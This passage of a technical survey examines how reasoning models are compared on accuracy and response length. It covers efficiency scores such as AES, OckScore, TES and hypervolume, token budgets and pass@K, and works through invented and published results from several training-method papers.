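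The CONCUR paper tests whether its method amounts to a change of weight by comparing it with GDPO at weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the length reward and the other conditioned reward. On writing tasks, CONCUR scored higher than GDPO at all three weights. In mathematics, it scored close to GDPO at a weight of 0. Testing three weights is more informative than testing only a weight of 1, but the comparison still leaves out response length.

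### Comparing rules over a whole sweep

Liu and colleagues' results with GRPO show how misleading a comparison at equal weights can be. These are the figures for the AIME:

| Reward | Length weight | Accuracy | Overlong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Conditioned | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% |

The ordinary reward at a weight of 0.25 matches the three-point accuracy gain that the conditioned reward seems to give at a weight of 1, with about a sixth as many overlong responses. On average over the five tests, it is more accurate and produces fewer overlong responses. At the other end of the sweep, however, the conditioned reward at a weight of 0.25 scores 56.8% on the AIME, higher than any policy trained with GRPO and the ordinary reward, though 51.2% of its responses are overlong.

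Comparing two rules fairly therefore requires varying each rule's setting until both cover the same range of lengths, then comparing their accuracy at each length. For the two GDPO sweeps, this would mean trying ordinary weights well below 0.25 and conditioned weights above 1. For Su and Cardie's method, the setting to vary is the reference accuracy, and for AMRP it is the starting preference among the rewards. The nominal weights need not match, because a weight of 1 sets a different trade-off between accuracy and length under each rule.

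## Can one score rank models on accuracy and length together?

One score can rank models, but only by fixing how much accuracy a given number of tokens is worth. An efficiency score is any formula that turns accuracy and length into a single number. The scores in common use put very different values on tokens, so they often disagree about which policy is better. A new set of invented policies shows how:

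| Policy | Accuracy | Realised length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 10,000 |
| P | 78% | 4,000 |
| Q | 82% | 8,000 |

Q dominates the baseline, but neither P nor Q dominates the other. Q is 4 percentage points more accurate than P but uses 4,000 more tokens, so Q is better for a user who values a point of accuracy more than 1,000 tokens, and P is better for a user who values it less.

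### Accuracy per token

The simplest score divides accuracy by length. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

E = 1,000 × correct answers / tokens generated

P scores 0.195, Q 0.103 and the baseline 0.080. A policy that writes twice as much must be twice as accurate to keep the same score, so Q would need an accuracy of 156% to match P. Random guessing can also outscore P. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, it would reach 10% accuracy, which at 100 tokens gives a score of 1.0, about five times P's.

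Kaiser and colleagues mainly want to explain why a model's score is low, so they split it into three factors:

E = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness given completion / average length

The completion rate is the share of responses that finish within the token budget, and correctness given completion is the share of finished responses that are right. These three invented models all score 0.1:

| Model | Completion rate | Correctness given completion | Average length (tokens) |
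|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% | 4,000 |
| Y | 100% | 40% | 4,000 |
| Z | 100% | 80% | 8,000 |

Model X often runs out of tokens, model Y finishes but is usually wrong, and model Z is accurate but wordy. A heavier length penalty might help X and Z, but it would not improve Y's reasoning.

The factors can overlap, because a response that runs out of tokens is also long and so lowers the score through both the completion rate and the average length. X's 80% may also make it look better than it is if it finished mostly easy questions.

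Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles in which the model must keep track of several people through a long list of changes. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 (92% against 89%) but used more tokens on average (6,897 against 5,869), so o3 had the higher score. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 76% and 75%, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini 14,416, so o4-mini's score was 2.3 times as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished but often ran out of tokens. Many of the other low-scoring models finished and got the answer wrong.

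The experiment ran 14 open-weight models on three more tests: GSM8K, ProofWriter (logical deduction) and ZebraLogic (puzzles with interlocking constraints). The table shows the rank correlation between each pair of tests, where 1 means both rank the 14 models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Pair of tests | Accuracy per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.59 |
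| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Accuracy per token ranks the models more consistently in five of the six pairs, although 14 models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. This consistency does not make it the better measure. On CogniLoad, the wordiest model wrote about nine times as many tokens per unit of work as the tersest. With differences that large, accuracy per token probably ranks models largely by wordiness, and a model that is wordy on one test tends to be wordy on the others.

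### OckBench's logarithmic penalty

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, subtract a penalty for length instead of dividing by it. Their OckScore, where T is the average number of tokens, is:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × log(T / 10,000)

The scores on their leaderboard match a version of this formula that uses the base-10 logarithm of 1 + T / 10,000, not the formula as printed. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 72.0% accuracy at 20,154 tokens and a published score of 67.21. The choice of version can change the ranking. The leaderboard version ranks Q above P, 79.4 to 76.5, while the printed formula with natural logarithms ranks P above Q, 87.2 to 84.2.

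In the leaderboard version, the penalty is light, reaching 10 points only at 90,000 tokens. The ranking of the 17 listed models therefore follows accuracy closely, and the less accurate model ranks higher in only 4 of the 136 pairs. For example, GPT-5.2 at low effort (41.5% accuracy, 5,003 tokens) ranks above DeepSeek-V3.2 (43.5%, 25,492 tokens).

The logarithm also penalizes each extra token less as responses get longer. A two-point gain in accuracy offsets about 5,800 extra tokens for a model that writes almost nothing, but about 29,000 for one that already averages 40,000. A user who pays the same for every token has no reason to give later tokens less weight.

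Du and colleagues chose the constants so that "short but dumb" models would not win and large commercial models would rank highest. The leaderboard is therefore not independent evidence that the commercial models use tokens better. Du and colleagues also took problems that the models solved between 10% and 90% of the time on average and kept the 200 on which response lengths varied most, so gaps in length are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

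### Gain over a model that does not reason

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, ask what reasoning adds. Their Token Economy Score (TES) compares a reasoning model with a version that answers directly:

TES = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

The score divides the accuracy gain, in percentage points, by how many times as many tokens the model uses. A score of 1 counts as breaking even, as when a model gains five points by using five times as many tokens. Suppose the non-reasoning version of the invented model scores 50% with 500 tokens. P then gains 28 points with 8 times the tokens and scores 3.5, while Q gains 32 points with 16 times the tokens and scores 2.0. But a policy with only 60% accuracy at 1,000 tokens would score 5.0, higher than either.

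TES measures the average return on all the tokens, so it can be a poor guide to whether a model should think a little longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort added 2.4 points of accuracy but lowered its TES from 1.24 to 0.87, below the break-even point. When Wani and colleagues scored this step alone, with high effort as the baseline, the result was 1.53. A developer who looked only at the overall score would therefore reject an increase in effort that more than breaks even on its own.

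The formula also gives the wrong ranking when reasoning lowers accuracy. A model that loses two points while using 5 times the tokens scores −0.4. If it used 50 times the tokens for the same loss, it would score −0.04, which counts as better.

The score also depends on the non-reasoning baseline. Wani and colleagues left one pair of Grok models out of their averages because the non-reasoning version generated 870,000 tokens and the reasoning version 48,000. Gemini models had no non-reasoning version, so the researchers compared them with the most accurate non-reasoning model from any developer. This comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models.

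### The accuracy efficiency score

The accuracy efficiency score (AES) comes from Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, a paper on shortening chains of thought. It measures both changes relative to a baseline:

AES = ΔL + 3 × ΔA, if accuracy rises or stays the same

AES = ΔL − 5 × |ΔA|, if accuracy falls

ΔL is the share of the baseline's tokens that the policy saves, and ΔA is the change in accuracy divided by the baseline's accuracy. The default weights are 1 for length, 3 for accuracy gained and 5 for accuracy lost. Luo and colleagues set the weight for lost accuracy higher to emphasise losses, but they do not derive the values. Later papers, including *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, have kept the same weights.

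P saves 60% of the baseline's tokens and loses 2.5% of its accuracy, so its AES is 0.6 − 0.125 = 0.475. Q saves 20% of the tokens and gains 2.5% in accuracy, so its AES is 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275. Q would score higher than P only if the weight on lost accuracy were above 13.

A longer baseline can also reverse the order of P and Q. If the baseline had the same accuracy but used 40,000 tokens, P would score 0.775 and Q 0.875, because their 4,000-token difference would be only a tenth of the baseline's length. The order changes at a baseline of 20,000 tokens.

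*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) calculates AES against two baselines, the untrained model and a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Against the untrained model, ordinary GRPO has a negative AES at two of the three model sizes because its longer responses outweighed its accuracy gains. The paper's method ranks first with either baseline.

Luo and colleagues' published scores do not follow their formula when accuracy falls. They asked the model Marco-o1 to solve problems as fast as possible, which lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 89.2% to 81.7% and its average length from 530 to 447 tokens. The formula gives −0.26, but the published score is 0.41, which comes from adding three times the accuracy loss instead of subtracting five times that loss. The error changes the ranking of the weaker methods. Averaged over three tests, the fast-solving prompt has a published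 score of 0.20, above the 0.08 for training on short correct solutions. The formula gives about −0.18 for the prompt and 0.05 for the training. O1-Pruner raised accuracy on every test, so its scores are correct and it still ranks first.

### Length-normalised accuracy

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, multiply accuracy by a factor that falls as length approaches a maximum, M:

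Length-normalised accuracy = accuracy × √(1 − L / M)

With M = 16,000, P scores 67.5 and Q scores 58.0. With M = 64,000, P scores 75.5 and Q scores 76.7. Q takes the lead when M passes about 46,000. If a developer raised the maximum length past that point for a few very hard questions, Q would overtake P even if both policies wrote the same responses as before.

The choice of M also affects the ranking in the paper's own results. On the 2024 AIME, one variant of the training method scored 40.0% with 5,138 tokens, and the full method scored 33.3% with 2,943. With M = 8,192, the full method has the higher length-normalised accuracy, 26.7 against 24.4. With M above about 10,100, the variant would rank higher.

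Liu, Cao and colleagues used M = 8,192 for two DeepSeek models and M = 3,000 for a Qwen model that writes shorter responses. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen model reached 80.8% accuracy with 727 tokens and scored 70.3, while one of the trained DeepSeek policies reached 80.6% with 779 tokens and scored 76.7. The Qwen model was more accurate and used fewer tokens, yet it scored 6.4 points lower. This doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, because it compares only policies trained from the same model, but readers cannot use the scores to compare different models.

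### Scores calculated from a curve

Some scores summarise results at several token budgets. Aggarwal and colleagues average their finished-only measure, overthinking-adjusted accuracy (OAA), over all thresholds from 0 to 1,000 thinking tokens, which gives the area under the OAA curve. This is equivalent to scoring each correct response as 1 − (thinking tokens / 1,000), with a minimum of zero. A correct response scores 0.75 if it uses 250 thinking tokens and zero if it uses 1,001 or 30,000. P and Q would therefore both score zero if all their responses used more than 1,000 thinking tokens.

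The low limit makes sense for the easy questions in their OverthinkingBench, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre. A companion test, UnderthinkingBench, contains difficult puzzles and competition mathematics, and its score is plain accuracy. OptimalThinkingBench combines the two results into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × area × hard accuracy / (area + hard accuracy)

The F1 score is close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model has to do well on both tests to score high. o3 scored highest of the 33 models tested, with an area of 78.6, a hard accuracy of 65.0% and an F1 of 71.1.

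F1 can hide a large difference in ability. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B has an area of 95.8 and a hard accuracy of 14.0%, for an F1 of 24.5. With thinking turned on, its hard accuracy rises to 47.7%, but its area falls to 16.3 because it averages 1,588 thinking tokens on easy questions, for an F1 of 24.3. Someone with only hard problems to solve would much prefer the thinking version. F1 also doesn't measure length on the hard questions, so a model could write ten times as much on them without changing its score.

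Hypervolume gives a whole set of operating points a single score. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with several rewards, converts length L, in tokens, to an efficiency of 1 − L / 8,192 and plots it against accuracy. A rectangle extends from each operating point to a fixed corner, the reference point, at zero accuracy and 8,192 tokens. Hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlap once.

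With the reference point at 16,000 tokens, P alone covers an area of 0.78 × 0.75 = 0.585 and Q alone covers 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. Together they cover 0.605, because Q adds a strip 0.04 high and 0.5 wide to P's area. The baseline adds nothing because Q dominates it. The advantage over the other scores is that, for a fixed reference point, a new point on the frontier always adds area and a dominated one never does.

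A model's hypervolume depends on how many token budgets the evaluator tests. Fang and colleagues cut off the same responses at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, their starting model has a hypervolume of 0.171 with only the largest budget and 0.296 with all three. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same budgets for every model.

The choice of reference point can also decide which model ranks higher. Over five mathematics tests, a policy trained with a rival method, GD²PO, has an average hypervolume of 0.513, compared with 0.493 for the starting model. At the largest budget, the GD²PO policy uses fewer tokens (1,456 against 3,165) but is about 5 points less accurate (60.3% against 65.5%). With the reference point at 16,384 tokens, a rough calculation from the average accuracies and lengths puts the starting model ahead, with a hypervolume of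 0.58 against 0.56.

### The token price in each score

Each score implies how many points of accuracy 1,000 more tokens must add to leave the score unchanged. The table gives this number for small changes from P and from Q. It uses a limit of 16,000 tokens for length-normalised accuracy and hypervolume, and the non-reasoning version with 50% accuracy at 500 tokens for TES.

| Score | Price at P (points) | Price at Q (points) |
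|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per token | 19.5 | 10.3 |
| TES | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Hypervolume of a single point | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| Length-normalised accuracy | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| AES | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| OckScore, leaderboard version | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Moving from P to Q adds one point of accuracy per 1,000 extra tokens. Five of the scores rank P higher because they require a gain of more than one point to offset 1,000 extra tokens. OckScore requires less than one point, so it ranks Q higher. At P, the largest required gain is more than 60 times the smallest.

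AES gives accuracy a weight of 5 when a policy is less accurate than the baseline and 3 when it is more accurate. Luo and colleagues wanted to discourage losses of accuracy, but the lower weight on gains also makes it harder for a policy to raise its score by thinking longer and solving more problems.

### A single score or the whole curve?

Leaderboards need a single score to order models, and automated searches over training settings need one to maximise. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, for example, uses AES to rank 12 configurations of its method. Choosing the score before the experiment also makes it harder for developers to pick whichever token budget makes their model look best.

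But a single score ranks models the same way for users with different needs. It also hides why a model did poorly, as Kaiser and colleagues' three factors show. A curve of accuracy against tokens keeps this information and lets each user choose an operating point, though it does not determine which policy is better when two curves cross.

There is more reason to show the curve in a published comparison, because readers can calculate any score from the accuracies and lengths but cannot recover those values from a score. If there is only room for a sentence, the break-even exchange rate between tokens and accuracy is more useful than a score. Readers learn more from "Q is better if 1,000 tokens are worth less than one point of accuracy" than from "P scores 0.475 and Q scores 0.275".

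Sometimes a score can rank models without setting how much accuracy a token is worth. On average over Luo and colleagues' three tests, the O1-Pruner version of Marco-o1 was more accurate and produced shorter outputs than the original model and the three alternatives, so it would rank first however heavily the score penalized length.

### Choosing a score means choosing a reward weighting

A training reward and an efficiency score can be the same formula. With the invented baseline, AES ranks policies less accurate than the baseline by their accuracy minus 1.6 points per 1,000 tokens, which is also the average training reward with a simple length penalty of 0.016 per 1,000 tokens. A developer who trains with this penalty directly optimises the test score. A developer whose users care more about accuracy might subtract only 0.005 per 1,000 tokens. Their policy would probably write more and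 have a lower AES, even if it suited those users better.

Luo and colleagues' results show how the weights in a score can determine which reward weights rank best. They trained Marco-o1 four times, each with a different reward weight on correctness, and every resulting policy was more accurate than the original model. The table gives each policy's average accuracy and length. The last three columns show its AES, recalculated from those averages with three different weights on accuracy gained.

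| Correctness weight in training | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | AES, weight 0 | AES, weight 1 | AES, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.8% | 527 | **0.435** | 0.454 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 532 | 0.429 | **0.465** | 0.535 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 554 | 0.406 | 0.452 | **0.545** |
| 5 | 76.3% | 656 | 0.296 | 0.336 | 0.415 |

Luo and colleagues concluded that a correctness weight of 2 gave the best balance. If AES had given accuracy gains a weight of 0 or 1, they would have chosen a correctness weight of 0 or 1 instead. The results rule out only a correctness weight of 5, because the policy trained with 2 dominates the one trained with 5 on accuracy and length.

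A method whose training reward closely matches the score has an advantage over rivals trained for a different balance between accuracy and length. Liu, Cao and colleagues recommend length-normalised accuracy as a training reward, although they trained their own policies with a different one. A method could then lead on the score because it trains models better, or only because its reward penalises tokens about as much as the score does.

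An evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on the length penalty by ranking the same policies at several penalties, such as 0.5, 1 and 2 points per 1,000 tokens. P beats Q at a penalty of 2, ties with it at 1 and loses at 0.5, so a claim that either is more efficient needs to state the penalty.

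## How can models that run at different token budgets be compared?

An evaluator first has to decide what to hold equal. They can let each model stop on its own, give all models the same token budget, measure how many tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy, or average accuracy over the budgets that users will set. The same measurements can favour different models depending on the comparison.

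### Four comparisons

Suppose policy S was trained with a heavy length penalty and policy L with a light one. An evaluator tests both on the same questions under three strict token budgets, or caps, and counts any response that reaches the cap before giving an answer as wrong. The figures are invented.

| Policy | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 55% | 56% |
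| L | 20% | 40% | 65% |

With a cap of 16,000 tokens, both policies almost always finish. S then averages 1,800 tokens per question and L averages 6,000.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural length | What does a user get without setting a limit? | L is 9 points more accurate but writes 4,200 more tokens |
| Same cap | Which model suits a user with this limit? | S leads at 2,000 and 4,000, L at 16,000 |
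| Same accuracy | How large a budget does each model need to reach a target? | For 50%, S needs 2,000 tokens and L about 8,800 |
| Range of budgets | Which model suits a user whose limits vary? | Depends on how often each limit applies |

At natural length, neither policy dominates the other, so the user must decide whether 2.1 points of accuracy are worth 1,000 tokens. A shared cap shows clearly which policy is more accurate, but the two may use very different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 16,000, L writes more than three times as much as S. The same-accuracy comparison works only for targets that both policies can reach, which excludes 60% because S levels off at 56%. The figure of 8,800 tokens for L is also an estimate, because it assumes that accuracy rises linearly between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

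### Crossing curves and expected use

The curves for S and L cross somewhere between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. To choose one policy for all budgets, the evaluator can weight each accuracy by how often users will set that budget:

Weighted accuracy = Σ u_b × A_b

Here u_b is the share of questions that users run at budget b, and A_b is the accuracy at that budget. If the three budgets are equally common, S has a weighted average accuracy of 53.7% and L has 41.7%. If 80% of questions get 16,000 tokens and the other two budgets get 10% each, L has 58.0% and S has 55.3%. L is better whenever more than 71% of questions get 16,000 tokens and the rest are split evenly between the smaller budgets.

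Equal weighting makes the result depend on which budgets the evaluator chose to test. If the evaluator adds budgets of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, at which neither policy improves any further, S's lead in the equal-weight average falls from 12 points to 3.6, even though the policies have not changed. A company can base the weights on its own records of model use. A published comparison can instead include the break-even share, such as the 71% above, so that readers can apply it to their own use.

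Accuracy curves measured on real models also cross. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports the average accuracy of six models on four mathematics tests, counting every response over the token budget as wrong. The table shows the three models that had the highest accuracy at one or more budgets.

| Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | No effective limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
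| Step-Flash | **40.9%** | 53.4% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.1% | **58.6%** | **73.8%** | **90.4%** | **91.4%** | 91.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7.8% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 55.9% | 80.0% | **92.2%** |

Qwen 3.6 Plus is the most accurate model when there is no token limit, but it leads Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.8 points and trails it by 11.4 points at 32,000 tokens. If a user's questions are divided between those two settings, Qwen is the better choice only if more than 93% of them have no limit. Step-Flash has the lowest unlimited accuracy of the six models, but it beats Gemini 3 Flash overall if at least 30% of questions are run at 2,000 tokens and the rest without a limit.

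### Tight caps and loose caps

A tight token cap puts a model at a disadvantage if it wasn't trained to work within one. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting and averaging lists of numbers. When they limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 72% to 44%. The Qwen3 models they tested under this cap normally averaged about 2,800 to 3,600 tokens, roughly three times the limit. Much of the drop is therefore probably due to unfinished responses, not an inability to do arithmetic.

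Comparing models at their natural length gives better evidence that some of them think too much than comparing them under a token cap. Without a cap, Phi-4, which does not write long chains of thought, scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, scored 72.2% with 6,066. A cap of 1,024 tokens would widen Phi-4's lead, but mostly because its responses usually fit within the cap.

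A high token limit can hide the benefit of training a model to be brief. On the 2024 AIME, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model, which Liu and colleagues trained with a strict length limit, was about as accurate as the original model. Its responses were about three-quarters shorter on average, but accuracy alone doesn't reflect that saving. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original could score at most 14.4%, because only that share of its responses in the *GDPO* experiments fit within the limit.

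Liu and colleagues also compared the policies at cutoffs of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens on AIME and Olympiad Bench. They allowed between 1 and 128 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. At both model sizes, they report that DLER solved more questions than the original model and two other models trained to give shorter responses, Laser-DE and LC-R1, at every number of attempts. Its lead was largest at the 4,000-token cutoff.

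DLER had that same cutoff in training, so the test suits it particularly well. Its lead over the original model mostly shows that the original was not trained for such a limit. Its lead over Laser-DE is more informative, because Laser-DE had a training target of about 4,096 tokens. Even so, Laser-DE's average response on the AIME was longer than that, and the cutoff would have ended many of its responses.

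An evaluator can make a tight token cap fairer by letting each model use its best available setting for that budget, such as low reasoning effort or a forced answer just before the cap. Carlon and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss showed how much this can change the results. But if users cannot change the settings or force an answer, the plain cap is the right test for them.

### Equal budgets and equal accuracy in one study

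*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* compares models at equal budgets and at equal accuracy, and the choice of token cap affects both results. The paper's training method identifies the parts of a response where the model is relatively confident and discourages other tokens once the response gets too long. The paper applies it to five small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

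In the equal-budget comparison, commercial models were prompted to think for at most 2,048 tokens, while the small models had a cap of 8,192 tokens and no such instruction. These limits are comparable only because the trained small models used about 2,000 tokens on average. The paper later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with a budget of about 8,000 tokens as a check. The table shows simple averages over the four mathematics tests.

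| Model | Limit | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 8,192 | 62.7% | 1,476 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,048 | 41.7% | 1,716 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 8,000 | 88.7% | 3,110 |

With the larger budget, Gemini goes from 21 points behind the trained Qwen model to 26 points ahead. On the 2025 AIME alone, Gemini's accuracy rises from 10% to 80%. Qwen still uses fewer than half as many tokens, so neither model is better on both accuracy and token use. According to the paper, its 2,048-token instruction is a way to control costs and does not match budgets perfectly.

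The paper's own averages for Gemini are 54.4% and 88.0% because it weights tests by number of questions for the commercial models but not for the small ones. This inconsistency makes the trained model's lead at the smaller budget look like 8 percentage points instead of 21.

The 2,048-token limit was probably a hard cap as well as an instruction. Kimi K2 averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on the AIME and scored 0%, which suggests that software cut off every response. A model can plan a shorter solution if it is told the limit, but a hard cap may cut it off before it reaches an answer.

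The smallest model gives the clearest comparison at similar accuracy. After training, it scored 42.3% with 2,023 tokens. Two rival methods, PEAR and ETR, started from the same model and scored 41.8% with 4,240 tokens and 42.2% with 4,566 tokens, respectively. All three had the same token cap, so the comparison is fair at these settings, and it shows a saving of more than half the tokens.

Under an 8,192-token cap, one trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.3% with 2,026 tokens, nearly matching the original's 62.4% with 6,132. But the original often reached the cap, and it averaged 7,683 tokens on the AIME. In another experiment in the same paper, the original scored 77.1% with an average of 8,728 tokens, which is possible only with a higher cap. The original, given room to finish, can therefore score about 15 points higher than either model did under the 8,192-token cap.

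### Spending the budget on several responses

A user with a fixed budget can also generate several short responses instead of one long one. Liu and colleagues evaluated this approach with pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K responses is correct. They timed the runs on a single NVIDIA H100 processor, which generated the K responses in parallel. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models on the 2024 AIME. Each token total is K times the model's average response length.

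| Model | Responses (K) | pass@K | Total tokens | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 55.4% | 13,000 | 93 |
| DLER | 4 | 66.7% | 13,000 | 27 |
| Original | 4 | 77.8% | 53,000 | 144 |
| DLER | 16 | 75.2% | 52,000 | 34 |
| Original | 16 | 83.3% | 212,000 | 221 |
| DLER | 64 | 79.6% | 207,000 | 55 |
| DLER | 256 | 83.3% | 827,000 | 85 |

The ranking depends on what the evaluator holds equal. With the same number of responses, the original model is ahead whenever K is above 1. With the same number of tokens, DLER leads by 11 points at 13,000 tokens, but the original leads at the two larger totals by 3 to 4 points, which is only about one problem on a 30-problem test. With the same amount of time, DLER is well ahead, because the processor can generate 256 of its short responses in less time than it takes to generate one average response from the original.

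At equal accuracy, the faster model can use more tokens. DLER reaches 83.3% in 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original model, but generates 3.9 times as many tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, DLER uses both less time and fewer tokens. It reaches 80% in 52 seconds with 128 responses, while the original takes 229 seconds with 64 responses and DLER generates about 40% as many tokens.

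Liu and colleagues conclude that DLER gives about 28 points more accuracy than the original model in less time, but they compare 256 attempts by DLER with one by the original. The original's single answer is right 55.4% of the time, whereas a user of DLER gets 256 answers and still has to find the right one. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time.

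Pass@K therefore describes what users get only if there is a way to pick out a correct answer. Mode accuracy is the better guide for users who have to take a majority vote. Liu and colleagues report only pass@K for these runs, so the comparison does not show which model would be better for voting.

### Sweeping the baselines

A researcher who tunes a new method but runs each baseline at a single setting may be comparing the best point on one curve with a poor point on another. The researcher also needs to run each baseline at several values of whatever setting controls its output length.

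Results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a gain. To test whether training does more than cut responses short, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* capped the original model at 2,048 tokens. The capped model scored 31.9%, and 93% of its responses hit the cap. The trained version scored 62.3% with a similar average length, a lead of 30 points. But when the paper turned off thinking in the original model for a different experiment, that model scored 53.0% with an average of 1,943 tokens, which reduces the lead to 9 points. The run without thinking may have had a higher cap, but few users who wanted short responses would choose the capped model instead.

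*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) varies the settings of some of its baselines. Its method, PUMA, ends the reasoning when a new step mostly repeats the previous one and the model gives a stable, confident trial answer. Two of the baselines use prompts instead. Concise CoT sets a word limit for the whole response, and Chain of Draft sets one for each step. The main results show each prompt at a single limit, but the paper also tests both prompts at a range of limits.

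The main results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaged over five tests, show why a sweep is needed. Min and colleagues also tested two versions of PUMA with one component removed, and the table includes them because they happen to save more tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| PUMA, checking for an answer at every step | 56.1% | 46.0% |
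| PUMA, without the confidence requirement | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Chain of Draft | 49.4% | 56.6% |
| Concise CoT | 50.4% | 58.6% |

PUMA is 9.8 points more accurate than Concise CoT, but Concise CoT saves far more tokens. Without its confidence requirement, PUMA saves nearly as many, and its lead shrinks to 3.3 points. A properly tuned PUMA might be more accurate at that length, and Concise CoT might be more accurate with a looser word limit.

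A method that uses more tokens than another should at least beat a random mix of the other method and full thinking that uses the same number of tokens. Randomly sending 61% of questions to Concise CoT and the rest to full thinking would save 35.6% of tokens, the same as PUMA, and average 53.4% accuracy. PUMA's accuracy is almost 7 points higher, so its advantage over Concise CoT does not come only from using more tokens.

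Testing each method at a single setting also leaves many comparisons undecided. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares ten versions of Qwen3-8B on seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, common sense and long documents. Its two methods, Adaptive-Answer and Format-Adaptive-Answer, penalise tokens that come after the first correct answer in a response. The table gives average accuracy and response length, ordered from shortest to longest.

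| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised length penalty | 64.8% | 4,583 | Yes |
| Cutoff at 8,000, then 4,000 | 66.9% | 5,434 | Yes |
| Format-Adaptive-Answer | 68.7% | 5,925 | Yes |
| Soft length penalty | 67.6% | 5,954 | No |
| Cutoff at 8,000 | 68.6% | 6,337 | No |
| Adaptive-Answer | 69.0% | 6,349 | Yes |
| TWYN | 68.8% | 6,841 | No |
| Fine-tuning on short correct responses | 69.7% | 7,536 | Yes |
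| Cutoff at 16,000 | 69.8% | 7,633 | Yes |
| Original model | 69.9% | 8,298 | Yes |

Seven of the ten versions are on the frontier, and in 42 of the 45 possible pairs neither version dominates the other. The paper similarly describes the soft length penalty as neither dominating nor dominated on any test except the 2024 AIME, but its detailed results contradict this. On MATH-500, for instance, Adaptive-Answer is more accurate than the soft penalty (94.0% against 93.4%) and its responses are slightly shorter.

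The paper uses the area under the finished-only curve to rank versions that neither dominate nor are dominated. All budgets up to the original model's average length count equally. Format-Adaptive-Answer ranks first with 76.6. However, the published areas cannot have been calculated with the paper's formula, because the original model's average area (71.6) is higher than its accuracy (69.9%). Under the formula, the area cannot exceed accuracy, since a response counts only if it is both correct and within the budget.

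The three cutoff settings allow a more direct comparison because they test one simple baseline at several lengths. Straight lines between their results show what mixtures of the cutoff policies would score at each length. At Format-Adaptive-Answer's length of 5,925 tokens, a mixture would score 67.8%, which is 0.9 points lower than Format-Adaptive-Answer. Adaptive-Answer is 0.4 points above the line, fine-tuning on short responses is almost exactly on it, and TWYN and the soft penalty are each about 0.3 points below. The normalised penalty produces shorter responses than any of the cutoffs, so comparing it with this baseline would require training with a tighter cutoff.

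## How does task difficulty change which reward weighting looks best?

A heavier length penalty often looks good on easy tasks, where it removes tokens that added little, and bad on hard ones, where correct answers may need long responses. This pattern can also reverse, because some training rewards penalize each token far more on easy questions than on hard ones. Which weighting looks best therefore depends on the mix of tasks and on how the evaluator averages results and defines difficulty.

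### One weight on easy and hard tests

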